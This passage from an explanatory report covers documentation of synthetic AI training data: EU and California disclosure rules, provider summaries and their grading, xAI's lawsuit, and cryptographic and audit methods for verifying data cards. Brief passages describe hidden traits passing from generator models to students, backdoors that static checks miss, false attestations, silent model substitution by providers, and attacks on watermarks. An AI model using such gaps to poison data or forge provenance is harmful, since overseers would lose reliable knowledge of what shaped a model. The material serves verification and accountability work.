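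A provider that uses someone else's public synthetic corpus reports it under publicly available datasets, not in section 2.5, and can truthfully answer "no" to that section's first question. Providers must name and link to each "large" public dataset, meaning one that exceeds 3% of all the public data of the same type that they used. If a provider trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens. It would have to name FinePhrase, which has 486 billion tokens, but could cover SYNTH, which has almost 80 billion, with a general description. A link to FinePhrase leads to its prompt templates, so readers may learn more about a borrowed corpus than about one the provider generated itself.

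### How OpenAI and Google answered

OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra is dated 2 September 2026, the day before the model went on sale in the EU. In it, OpenAI reports synthetic text, images, video and audio generated by its own models, "including GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4", so the list of models may be incomplete. OpenAI adds that specialised internal and third-party models also generated data, but does not name them or describe their training.

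Even the names of the generators are imprecise. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin tracks EU summaries online in *GPAI Training Transparency*, which lists Luna, Terra and Sol as separate versions of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's answer could refer to any of them. The lab found a summary for Luna but none for the other two. OpenAI also doesn't link to the summaries of its generators, although it has published one for GPT-5.5. That summary would add little, because OpenAI describes the text used for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in the same words.

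OpenAI goes beyond the form's questions in one respect. It says that the specialised models may generate examples for instruction following, reasoning, coding and safety, among other purposes, and that they fill gaps where training data is scarce. Readers can learn from this that generated text may have shaped the model's safety behaviour, but not how the generators wrote that text. Such details can matter. In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, a single rewriting step largely decided whether training on ethical advice worked.

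Google gives an even shorter answer for Gemini 3 Pro. It says it relied on "the externally available Gemini 3 family of models" and "may" have used fine-tuned internal models and others that are not general-purpose. The summary also says that later members of the Gemini 3 Pro family are based on Gemini 3 Pro. These later models could have generated data for one another but could hardly have done so for the original, which came first, so readers cannot tell which models generated data for which.

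A generator passes on hidden traits most readily to a model with the same base, so the relationship between the two models matters. OpenAI and Google each say that the model they describe is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier one, which makes the closest kind of relationship less likely. Neither company says whether any generator shared starting weights with its model.

Both companies left larger gaps in other parts of the form than in the section on synthetic data. In the field for the names of scraped domains, OpenAI lists types of website, such as research repositories and government resources, and Google does much the same. For synthetic data, the form is a bigger problem than the companies' answers. The blogger Kieran Maynard writes that the limit on what a summary can reveal is low "by design", and thinks the Commission set it that way to protect trade secrets.

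### Grading the summaries

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) graded these documents by dividing the template into small items and writing 242 tests, 28 of which cover the sections on synthetic data and other sources. Each test is worth 1 point if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is missing or unclear. The researchers gave more weight to the questions they thought more important.

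The tests produce a transparency score, which combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and a usefulness score, which combines accessibility and ease of understanding. Both scores exclude questions that do not apply, so a provider that used no synthetic data does not lose points for skipping the follow-up questions.

In January 2026, the researchers searched for summaries from six prominent developers (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI) and found none. In a wider search, they found four summaries and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, which Microsoft had not labelled as an EU summary. The table gives the documents' scores for synthetic and other data.

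| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 60% | 0% |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 100% | Not applicable |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 100% | 100% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 8.89% | 0% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 100% | Not applicable |

A provider with generators to report can score lower than one with none, so a score of 100% does not mean that a provider has described its generated data well. Bria states in its summary that it trained its model only on licensed data, so it had little else to disclose. Hugging Face lost marks partly because it left out the field for generators on the market and named them in the next field, where readers could still find them.

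Phi-4's low score reflects a more serious failure. Blankvoort and colleagues found the document sparse, with entire sections missing. When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft said that it follows the law on personal information. This is disappointing from the developer of Phi-1.5, a model trained mostly on synthetic textbooks.

The tests follow the template, so a summary can earn a genuine 100% without disclosing prompts, sampling settings or filter error rates. The scores also depend on two people's judgement. One graded each summary, and the other checked the grades with the first person's help. They recorded no disagreements, but because the check was not independent, this is weak evidence that other graders would agree. They also could not tell from a summary alone whether its contents were true.

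By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them. The 80 included at least one from each of the six developers that had published none in January. The table shows some of the lab's grades, which run from A+ to F and each cover a whole summary.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | PleIAs | A+ | A+ |
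| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

PleIAs, which ranks highest, trained Baguettotron only on SYNTH, a generated corpus that it has described in detail. Training on generated text evidently does not prevent good documentation. The developers of the most capable models receive middling to poor grades, although they have the most staff available to document their data.

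The group also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary but couldn't find one for. It calls that analysis preliminary, and some of the models may already be covered. For example, the list includes a Flash-Lite version of Gemini 3.1, which Google names in its summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family. The template allows one summary to cover several models if its contents apply to all of them.

### Enforcement since August 2026

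On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

Published summaries probably increased in large part because enforcement was about to begin. Providers are supposed to publish a summary by the day a model goes on the market. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 but dated the first version of its summary 2 July 2026, more than seven months later and one month before enforcement began.

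The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of the most advanced models, those with systemic risk, received extra questions. The AI Accountability Lab, citing the news outlet Euractiv, says the office is also investigating whether providers have complied with the duty to publish summaries.

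Enforcement can improve providers' answers, but only on the points the template covers. The European Commission says that the AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly and may order corrections. The AI Office could ask OpenAI which version of GPT-5.6 it meant, or insist on links to the generators' summaries. It could not fault a summary for leaving out the temperature, because the template does not cover it. Requiring such details would take a new template, and the Commission has said it will review the current one in light of experience.

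The public summary can leave out information that regulators have. Blankvoort and colleagues note that providers will meet most of the AI Act's requirements through internal or confidential documents. A vague answer in the summary is therefore weak evidence that a provider kept poor records or that regulators have not seen its records.

### California's twelve items

California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems that the public can use to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. The law covers systems released since January 2022 and companies that substantially modify someone else's model. *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), an alert from the law firm Goodwin, lists the twelve items the summary must include.

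The last item is whether the developer used synthetic data generation. Unlike the EU template, the law does not require the generator's name. Another item covers any cleaning, processing or modification of the datasets and the reason for it. This could include the use of a model judge, which section 2.5 does not cover. A third item is the number of data points, which developers may give as a range.

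OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's public systems in one short page. Its only sentence about generated data is "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." It says OpenAI processes data using "a variety of techniques" to improve its models' performance and accuracy. It gives the amount of data as "trillions of tokens" and refers readers to OpenAI's system cards for more.

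OpenAI named three generator models in its European disclosure but none in its California one. The most likely reason is that the EU asked which models generated the data, while California asked only whether any had. This suggests that more specific questions would produce more specific answers, at least about facts that a company does not consider sensitive.

Other developers' disclosures are similarly general. Goodwin found that Anthropic's was longer than OpenAI's and explained each item in turn, but that neither company identified specific datasets. Both list synthetic data among their broad categories, so a customer comparing the companies' generated data would learn only that both use it. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) mentions datasets made with "synthetic distilled data". The phrase implies that another model supplied the examples, but the statement's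 entry on sources does not identify that model.

Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* cites an AI-text detector's result to claim that a model wrote Anthropic's disclosure. Detectors make mistakes, and a model can draft an accurate document if someone gives it the facts. But if the claim is correct, Anthropic skipped the reflection that Gebru and colleagues wanted documentation to prompt.

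California's law is also weaker on enforcement. It does not define "high-level" and includes no compliance mechanism, according to Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026) discusses the possibility that the state could act through its general unfair competition law.

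### Are the details trade secrets?

xAI sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, three days before the state's training data law took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and said that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The next day, xAI posted a brief disclosure that it said revealed no trade secrets, but it argued that full compliance would require disclosing more.

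The company argued that California's law is unconstitutional because it takes the company's property without compensation by forcing it to reveal trade secrets, compels it to speak, and is too vague to follow. The company asked the court to block enforcement until the case was decided.

In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request to block California's AI training data law. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains his reasoning. Under California law, a trade secret must be valuable because others do not know it, and its owner must have taken steps to keep it secret. Bernal accepted that a dataset could qualify in principle, but xAI had written mostly about the industry in general. It had not claimed that its own datasets were unique, that they differed meaningfully in size from its competitors' or that its cleaning methods were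 distinctive.

The judge saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free speech, but that was not enough to block the law. He did not believe that information about training data would be useless to every consumer, but he wanted more evidence on whether the law requires more than it needs to. He considered the vagueness claim premature and pointed out that xAI had used "dataset", a word it called unclear, throughout its complaint.

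The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. The court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state told the court the law serves an important public interest in transparency.

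The judge's demand for specifics is also a good way to assess secrecy about generated data, because some facts would help a competitor much more than others. Developers have a strong case for keeping prompts secret. Kutasov and colleagues reduced misbehaviour far more by giving their generator extra instructions than by selecting good transcripts. A rival could copy such instructions in seconds and skip the work of finding them. Unfortunately, their large effect also makes the instructions some of the most important facts for anyone assessing safety.

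The exact share of generated text also has commercial value, since developers spend heavily on experiments to find the best mixture. The European Commission treats the precise mix as confidential for this reason. But it already uses broad ranges for the total amount of data, and it could use them for the generated share too. With a range such as "25% to 50%", readers would learn much more than they do from the current form, and competitors still wouldn't learn the exact mixture.

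Secrecy about a generator is harder to justify when anyone can pay to use it, and OpenAI and Google have both named some of their generators. A developer may prefer not to name a rival's model, to avoid embarrassment or a lawsuit, if the rival's terms forbid customers from using its output for training. But the model's name would have little value as a trade secret.

The argument for secrecy is weakest for filter error rates. The science company could report that its judge missed 10% of the faulty documents and rejected 10% of the sound ones without revealing the judge's prompt or even which model it used. These figures show how well a filter works but hardly help anyone build one. Poor results might harm sales, which gives the company a reason to hide them and customers a reason to want them. Neither the EU nor California asks for filter error rates.

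Some developers publish almost everything, so openness is possible, but it may hurt other companies more. NVIDIA sells chips and benefits when other companies train more models, so releasing its data and tools can help its main business. Companies that make their money by selling access to a model have more to lose by releasing theirs.

A reasonable rule would let developers withhold sensitive facts but require them to say that they have done so, much as the UK Data Service does for code. Under the two laws, when a disclosure omits a prompt, readers cannot tell whether the company considers it secret, failed to keep it or was not asked for it. Regulators or auditors could be given confidential access to facts that a company has good reason to withhold from the public.

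### The reasons behind the data

Will Orr objects to these laws on different grounds, arguing that knowing what a dataset contains reveals little about why its creators chose that material or how anyone could challenge the choice. He considers current disclosures too vague, but thinks more detail of the same kind would not make companies accountable either. He calls these disclosures "transparency theater," a phrase he borrows from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek.

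Orr's main example is web crawling. Large developers run their own crawlers, but outsiders do not know how these crawlers prioritise pages. The prioritisation can favour older, well-connected, English-language sites, and a list of domains would not explain why those sites were collected. Orr also thinks that documentation written afterwards makes a messy series of decisions look tidy and hides the points where a developer could have decided differently.

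Part of this criticism fits synthetic corpora well. Suppose the science company tested three temperatures and chose 0.7 because models trained on that version scored highest on a particular physics test. Readers could not learn this reason from the setting alone. If they knew it, they would treat the model's score on that test with caution, because the company had chosen its data to raise that score. Kutasov and colleagues reported their less successful attempts, which did much to show which steps mattered.

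In some respects, a generated corpus is easier to document than a web crawl, because software can save the prompts, settings and judge's instructions as it runs. These also record many of the developer's choices. For example, a system prompt with an instruction to be open about uncertainty shows much of what the developer wanted, even without an explanation. The EU and California have not yet asked for these details, so it is too early to say that detailed disclosure of generated data would fail.

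Asking for reasons does not guarantee useful answers. California already requires developers to explain how their datasets serve the purpose of the system. OpenAI answered that data helps its systems "better understand human language and the world", which would be true of almost any dataset. Developers would find it much harder to be this vague if they were asked which alternatives they tested and what they measured when choosing between them.

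## Can an outsider check that a data card is true?

An outsider who downloads a synthetic corpus can check part of its card against the text. In the science example, they could count the 8.84 million documents and read some of them, but they couldn't tell from the file which model wrote them, what sampling temperature it used, or that a judge rejected another 1.16 million. Readers have to rely on the card's backing for those facts, and the table lists five kinds, from weakest to strongest.

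| Backing | Who checks what | What can still be false |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes the card afterwards | Readers can compare it with the published text | Anything about how the developer made the text |
| A language model drafts the card | A person or another model can compare it with the developer's papers and files | Anything those papers and files omit or get wrong |
| Software compiles the card from logs | Someone with the logs can compare the two | Settings the service ignored, work outside the pipeline, edited logs |
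| The developer signs an attestation | Anyone can check that the file and the statement are the signed ones | The statement itself |
| The developer proves the training run cryptographically | Anyone can check that the model came from the committed data | The description of where the data came from |

### Cards written by hand

A card written after the work is over depends on memory and notes, and often nobody else checks it. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards*, had people compare hand-written model cards with ones written by seven language models. The scores appear to be average ranks among the eight versions, with 8 the best. Hand-written cards came last for completeness, with 1.92, but first for accuracy, with 6.66. Cards from Claude 3 Opus, the best of the models, scored 7.28 for completeness and 6.56 for accuracy.

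The main weakness of the human-written cards was therefore that they left things out. However, Hugging Face staff had rewritten these cards, and they had less reason than a developer to make a model look good. The result also concerns model cards, so it is only indirect evidence about data cards.

### Cards drafted by a language model

A language model can draft a card from the papers, code and settings files that a project leaves behind. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) tried this for 48 popular Hugging Face models in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compared each section of each draft with the files it cited, and GPT-5 settled disagreements. This check found no errors in 26 of the 48 model cards (54%) and one to three faulty sections, out of 34, in each of the others. Overall, about 2% of sections contained an error.

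In 60% of the errors, the draft did not match its source, for example by giving the wrong dataset size. Another 23% were claims that no source supported. A draft could also copy a number accurately and still be wrong, because a developer's own documents sometimes conflicted. For the model BLOOM, the settings file gives a vocabulary of 250,880 tokens and the paper gives 250,680.

Omissions were more common than errors in the section on training datasets, which matters most here. That section was empty in 17 of the 48 drafts, compared with 3 of the original cards. The drafts did better on the preprocessing section, which was empty in 7 of them, compared with 20 of the original cards.

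The 54% figure measures agreement with the developer's files. If a paper named the wrong model, a draft that repeated the name would count as correct. Toma and colleagues also did not check the jury's reported errors by hand. In a separate test, a model that only had to rearrange existing cards under standard headings still added or misread something in 147 of 1,440 sections (10%). Most of these errors were vague guesses about matters such as a model's intended users.

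Data cards are harder for language models to draft than model cards. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten language models draft both kinds from research papers. Three other models scored a sample of 500 drafts on a five-point scale, and all ten models scored about 0.2 to 0.4 points lower on data cards. The best, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, scored 4.30 on data cards and 4.55 on model cards. It filled in 70% of the fields in the reference data cards and 79% of those in the reference model cards. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the source papers, which tend to describe datasets only briefly.

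The winner's scores may be too high. Language models also wrote the reference cards, and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct had selected the evidence for them. One of the three judges came from the same model family.

Both studies used models that are now about a year old or older. Newer models would probably misreport fewer numbers, but no model can recover a temperature that nobody wrote down. Papers were the most useful source in the tests by Toma and colleagues, and a private corpus may not have one. A drafted card is best treated as a more complete version of a hand-written one that still needs to be checked against the original records.

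### Cards compiled from logs

Software can also build a card from the logs of the pipeline that generated the text. These logs can show what happened on each request, while a configuration file, such as the one NeMo Data Designer publishes, shows what the developer asked for. Suppose a provider switched the model name the science company was using to new weights on 11 March, halfway through the run. If the service returned a full identifier with every reply, the log and the card would both list two identifiers, but an engineer writing the card from memory would probably list one.

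An outsider with only the finished card can check little more than its arithmetic, for example that 10 million documents minus 1.16 million rejections leaves 8.84 million. Checking the other entries requires the logs.

Logs can be inaccurate even when no one has falsified them. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, point out that systems for tracking provenance record the intended configuration, which may differ from what the software did. For example, when OpenRouter dropped the temperature setting of 1.5 that Akimitsu had requested, a log of requests would still have included it. Logs also miss work outside the pipeline, such as 50,000 documents that an engineer generates on a laptop and adds by hand. Chang and Zhu found that their speech pipeline had logged aliases instead of exact versions, and a card generated automatically from those logs would have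 copied the aliases.

A developer could also edit the logs. A hash chain makes later edits detectable. As with DataDreamer's fingerprints, a hash function H gives each log entry a code that depends on the code before it:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, entryₜ)

Changing one log entry changes every later code in the chain. If the company published the latest code each evening, it could not rewrite that day's log without contradicting the published code. The chain would not stop the company from logging something false in the first place.

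### How a signature ties a card to a file

A signed attestation ties a statement about a file to the exact contents of that file. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes attestations for every stage of building a language model. Its design uses the open-source projects in-toto, which defines a format for statements about software, and Sigstore, which signs them. The science company could apply this design to its corpus as follows.

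1. The company runs SHA-256, a standard hash function, on the corpus file and gets a code of 64 characters. Changing one comma in any of the 8.84 million documents would produce a different code.
2. It writes an in-toto statement that contains this code and the generation record.
3. A Sigstore program creates a private key for signing and a public key for checking. It sends the public key to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, with a token from a login provider, such as Google, that identifies the company's account.
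4. Fulcio checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that links the public key to the account.
5. The program signs the statement, discards the private key, and records the signature and certificate in Rekor, a public log that accepts additions but not changes.

The statement might look like this, with the hashes and the two schema addresses shortened:

```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto-statement-v1",
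  "subject": [
    {
      "name": "kept-documents.jsonl",
      "digest": { "sha256": "4b7e...c913" }
    }
  ],
  "predicateType": "generation-record-v1",
  "predicate": {
    "generator": "examplemodel-large-2026-01-15",
    "systemPromptSha256": "a05d...7e42",
    "temperatureRequested": 0.7,
    "documentsBefore": 10000000,
    "documentsAfter": 8840000
  }
}
```

The statement's "subject" identifies the file, and its "predicate" contains the claims about it. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, software matches a statement to a file only by the file's hash, or digest, so renaming the corpus has no effect, and a different corpus with the same name fails the check.

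To verify the attestation, an outsider hashes the downloaded file and compares the result with the digest. Sigstore's software checks that the signature fits the public key, that the certificate names the expected account, that Fulcio issued it, and that Rekor contains the entry. According to Sigstore's *Overview*, a file that passes these checks comes from its expected source, and nobody has altered it since.

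The company can also commit to a prompt without revealing it, because the example contains only the prompt's hash. An auditor who later received the prompt in confidence could hash it and confirm that the company had not substituted another.

Because the match must be exact, the attestation no longer covers the corpus if someone removes one document or saves the same text in another file format. A developer who mixes the corpus with web pages needs a new statement that covers the mixture and lists the old digest as a source.

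Tools for signing models are more developed than tools for signing data cards. A format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) puts one signature over a list of files, which can include datasets. Google (2025) announced the first stable version of a library for signing models and described signing datasets as a future goal. The library's documentation, *model-signing 1.1.1*, lists signing model card information as a future idea. Tan and colleagues list claims about dataset versions, code, software and training settings, but none about the prompts or temperature used to generate text, so the science company would have to define those fields itself.

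Tan and colleagues propose an automatic gate that checks attestations before a file enters training. The gate would admit the file, block it, or quarantine it until someone supplied the missing evidence. Developers who train on other people's corpora could use it to refuse any corpus without a signed generation record. The four-page paper contains a plan for testing the gate but no results.

### What a valid signature leaves open

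In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious software packages under the identity of TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries. The packages had valid provenance attestations that pointed to the correct code and release process. According to SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for such records, the attackers planted code in a cache that TanStack's release process loaded. The code took a login token from the computer's memory and used it to publish the packages. SLSA concluded that the valid attestations had not protected users.

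If someone slipped 500 harmful documents into the science corpus before the company hashed it, the company's signature would cover them too. Sigstore's *Security model* warns that a stolen identity can lead to unauthorised certificates. These appear in a public log, but Fulcio does not monitor it, so someone else has to.

The company itself could make a false attestation. It could generate the documents with a cheap model, name an expensive one in the statement, and still get a valid signature, because none of the five steps tests which model wrote the text.

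The steps also don't test whether the text is harmless. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that static checks cannot fully detect subtle backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a rare trigger activates. A preference that a student model can absorb from lists of numbers would be at least as hard to find in a corpus.

Signing the card is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and establishes who made a claim and when. If the logs later contradicted the card, the company could not quietly replace it and deny that the old one had existed.

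Special hardware could make a data card easier to verify. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can sign a report of which code it ran. Akgül and colleagues used one for the software around their fine-tuning runs, and it added 3% to 6% to the running time. If a generator ran inside such an environment, and the signed report covered the weights, prompts and output, a developer could no longer log a different model from the one it ran. Outsiders would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Running a whole language model this way would also be more demanding than the setup Akgül and colleagues tested.

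### Proving that a model trained on the corpus

A company could publish a well-documented corpus and train its model on other data. Akgül and colleagues note that tests on the finished model cannot reliably show whether it trained on a particular record. Their method, Verifiable Fine-Tuning, therefore requires the developer to commit to the data before training starts.

The developer first hashes each example together with labels for its source, licence and preprocessing, which produces a code for each example. Software then hashes these codes in pairs and repeats this with the results until one code remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last code, its root, commits the developer to every example. For the 8.84 million science documents, 24 codes would be enough to prove that a given document was in the committed corpus.

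During training, the developer produces a zero-knowledge proof for each step. Such a proof convinces a verifier that a calculation was correct without revealing the private data in it. Here it covers three facts:

- the examples in the batch came from the committed corpus
- the software updated the model by the declared method, within a stated margin for rounding
- the step began with the weights that the previous step had produced

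The software then combines the proofs for all steps into one. A verifier needs only that proof, the root, the declared training method, and hashes of the starting and finished models. When Akgül and colleagues deliberately changed the learning rate during a run, the proof failed.

The developer does most of the computation, since verification takes under half a second in all three systems below. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures for the other two.

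| System | What one proof covers | Size of the model | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One full training step | 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | One step with LoRA at rank 8 | Not given | 16.8 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | One evaluation on 512 tokens, no training | 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41 to 59 seconds |

At Kaizen's rate, proving a 100,000-step run for a model that is tiny by current standards would take about 2.8 years. Verifiable Fine-Tuning looks much faster. One pass through the science corpus in batches of 64 would take about 138,000 steps, and a server with four graphics processors would need about 27 days to prove them.

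That estimate is probably too low for a useful model. Liang and colleagues needed at least 41 seconds to prove the main operations of one forward pass over 512 tokens, using models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. A forward pass only calculates the model's output. A training step also includes a backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights, and Akgül and colleagues used longer sequences of 2,048 tokens. Akgül and colleagues had a more powerful server, but that alone is unlikely to explain the difference, and they do not name the model they trained. Liang and colleagues, writing a year later, call it impractical to prove every backward pass of a large language model with current techniques.

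Verifiable Fine-Tuning is also limited to small LoRA corrections to a public model, so the training of the public model itself remains unproved. The method provides strong evidence about what a developer did with a corpus, but it takes the data's labels as given, so it provides no evidence about who or what wrote the corpus. The proof can show that at most 5% of the training examples were labelled "medical", but not that the labels were right. If the science company labelled a cheap model's documents as the work of examplemodel-large, every proof would still pass.

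Liang and colleagues leave training out of the proof, which avoids the computation needed to prove it. The developer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses test passages, and the developer proves how the model scored on them. Because the weights are fixed first, the developer cannot tune the model to the test. The proof can support a claim about the model's behaviour, but it contains no information about the training data, so it cannot confirm a data card.

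### When the generator is a closed service

A company that runs an open model can publish a hash of the weights file. An outsider can then download the same file, compare the hashes and try to regenerate some of the documents. The science company used a hosted model, so it has only the name that the service returned. It can truthfully attest that it requested examplemodel-large and received a reply with that label, but it cannot establish which weights produced the reply.

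Even a company that names its models carefully can sign a false data card in good faith. Liang and colleagues describe a threat in which a service silently runs a cheaper or weaker model than the one it advertises. Better logging by the company would not reveal the substitution.

The simplest remedy is for the provider to add its own attestation to the company's. With each batch of replies, the provider could sign a statement giving hashes of the weights, the prompts and the text. The company could then no longer misreport the model without the provider's help, though readers would still have to take the provider's word for the weights.

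Cryptography could remove some of the need for that trust. Researchers have built systems, such as zkLLM and zkGPT, that let a provider commit to its model's weights and prove that they produced a given output. But the proofs are slow to generate. Liang and colleagues needed 131 seconds to prove the main operations of one evaluation of a 13-billion-parameter model on 512 tokens. At that rate, 10 million documents of about that length would take about 41 years on one graphics processor.

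The provider could instead prove which model wrote a random sample of the documents. Proving a thousand documents would take about 36 hours, and if another model had written 1% of the corpus, a sample of that size would almost certainly include some of that model's text. The company and the provider would have to commit to the corpus and the weights before the auditor chose the sample. At a temperature of 0.7, the proof would also have to cover the random draws that selected each token, because almost any model gives some probability to text that another model wrote.

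Watermarks take fewer resources than proofs about training but provide weaker evidence. A provider can make a model choose words in a statistical pattern that a detector can later find. Akgül and colleagues cite attacks that remove such patterns or steal the keys used to create them, and they consider watermarks a supplement to the proofs.

Even a proven hash would only identify the weights. Only the provider can tell the corpus maker which base model the generator came from and what text it was fine-tuned on, and both affect which hidden traits a student is likely to acquire. A lab that generates text with its own unreleased model has the weights and training records, so it could show both to an evaluator, even though the model is just as closed to the public.

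### What an embedded evaluator would need

An embedded evaluator is an outside expert who works inside a company with access to its systems. They could check much of what signatures and proofs do not verify, as long as they can see the original records and not just extracts the company has selected.

| Access | What the evaluator could check |
|---|---|
| Every request and reply, with model identifiers, dates and error messages | Whether the card gives the right generator, prompts and settings |
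| All generated text, including rejected documents and the judge's scores | Whether the counts are right and the filter worked as described |
| The code and its history of changes | Whether the pipeline included steps that the card omits |
| Storage and lists of computing jobs | Whether anyone generated text outside the logged pipeline |
| The generator's weights, or the provider's usage and billing records | Whether the logged model was the one that ran |
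| The list of files that the training run loaded, with hashes | Whether the model trained on the corpus that the card describes |

Software could do much of the comparison by hashing all 8.84 million documents and looking for each hash among those of the logged replies. A document without a match would mean that someone had edited it or added it from elsewhere. The evaluator should also search in the other direction, to find logged replies that are missing from both the corpus and the rejected text. For a pipeline that rewrites its drafts, the comparison works only if the company has saved the text after every step.

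Billing records are useful because the company does not write them. If the card named examplemodel-large but the invoice listed 10 million requests to examplemodel-small, the evaluator could spot the error without seeing any weights. A matching invoice would be weaker evidence, since a provider that secretly substituted a model would probably bill for the advertised one. To rule that out, the evaluator would need similar access at the provider, which a corpus maker cannot grant.

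The evaluator could publish the result without exposing the company's prompts. Because in-toto matches statements to files by the files' digests, anyone can sign a separate statement about the same corpus. The evaluator could sign one saying that every document matched a logged reply, that the invoices listed the same model, and that nobody outside the provider had checked the weights.

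## Where does a data card fit in a safety case?

Suppose an evaluator has confirmed every entry on the science company's data card. The company then trains a tutoring model on the corpus and wants to show that the model is safe for schools. One danger is that the model will invent facts, for example about which household chemicals a pupil can safely mix. The card describes the corpus, not the model's behaviour, so the safety case has to connect the two.

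### One claim in four parts

The company might claim that training on this corpus did not teach the model to invent facts. That claim is true if four smaller claims are true.

| Claim | In the science example | What a good data card offers |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The model trained on this exact corpus | A checksum and a document count to compare with the training files |
| Production | The company made the corpus as the card describes | The generator, prompts, settings, filters and counts |
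| Content | Fewer than 1 document in 200 contains an invented fact | The result of a test, if someone ran one |
| Effect | Training on a corpus with so few invented facts does not teach this model to invent them | Nothing about this model |

The use claim is easy to overlook. If an engineer trained on the unfiltered file by mistake, about 1 document in 50 would contain invented facts, and the card would accurately describe a file that wasn't used. An auditor could catch the mistake by comparing checksums.

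The production claim matters because some causes of a model's behavior leave no visible sign in the training text, so anyone testing the corpus's content could miss them. For example, a liking for cats passed from a teacher model to student models through lists of numbers. To rule out such transfer, the company would have to add a condition about origin to its content claim, such as that an unrelated model wrote the documents. It could support that condition only with a record of how it made the corpus.

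A data card can support the content claim only by reporting evidence gathered elsewhere. Someone has to read a sample of documents and count the faulty ones, or test a classifier that does so, before the card can include the count. No format requires error rates, so a card with every field filled in may contain no evidence for this claim.

The effect claim is about how a model learns, and a description of the text is a poor guide to that. In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, transcripts of good behaviour improved Claude less than advice on other people's dilemmas did, even though the advice looked less like the test. To support the effect claim, the company could train two copies of the model, one with the science corpus and one with ordinary web text in its place, and compare how often each invents facts. If the model is very large, the company would probably run the comparison on smaller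 ones, and would then need a reason to think the result carries over to the large one.

Even if all four claims are true, the model may have learned from other training data to invent facts. An argument about one corpus is therefore of little use without a wider case for the rest of the model's training. Such an argument resembles what EUROCONTROL's *Safety Case Development Manual* (2006) calls a "project" safety case, which covers one substantial change to an air traffic service. A "unit" safety case covers the whole service in daily operation. A project case normally deals only with risks that the change creates or alters, and it relies on an assumption, or on evidence from the unit case, that the service was tolerably safe beforehand.

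### Direct and backing evidence

Direct evidence supports a claim about the system itself, and backing evidence shows that people can trust the direct evidence. In *EUR RVSM* (2008), a set of slides for a workshop on air traffic safety, Fowler lays out a seven-part argument. Six parts rest on direct evidence, and the other is the claim that this evidence is trustworthy. Fowler recommends supporting that claim with evidence about the processes, tools and techniques that produced the direct evidence, and about the competence of the people who used them.

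Suppose a chemistry teacher reads 2,000 documents from the finished science corpus and finds five with invented facts. The count is direct evidence for the content claim. Backing evidence would show that the company drew the sample at random, that the teacher read the final version of the file, and that a chemistry teacher can recognise mistakes about astronomy. If the teacher can't recognise those mistakes, the true number of faulty documents could be much higher.

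A data card can serve as direct or backing evidence. Its entry for the generator is direct evidence for the production claim and needs backing from logs, a signed attestation or an evaluator's check. Its description of how the company drew the sample is backing evidence for the teacher's count. The established formats provide little evidence of the data collectors' competence. A datasheet records who collected the data and how much they earned, but a safety case must also establish whether they could do the job.

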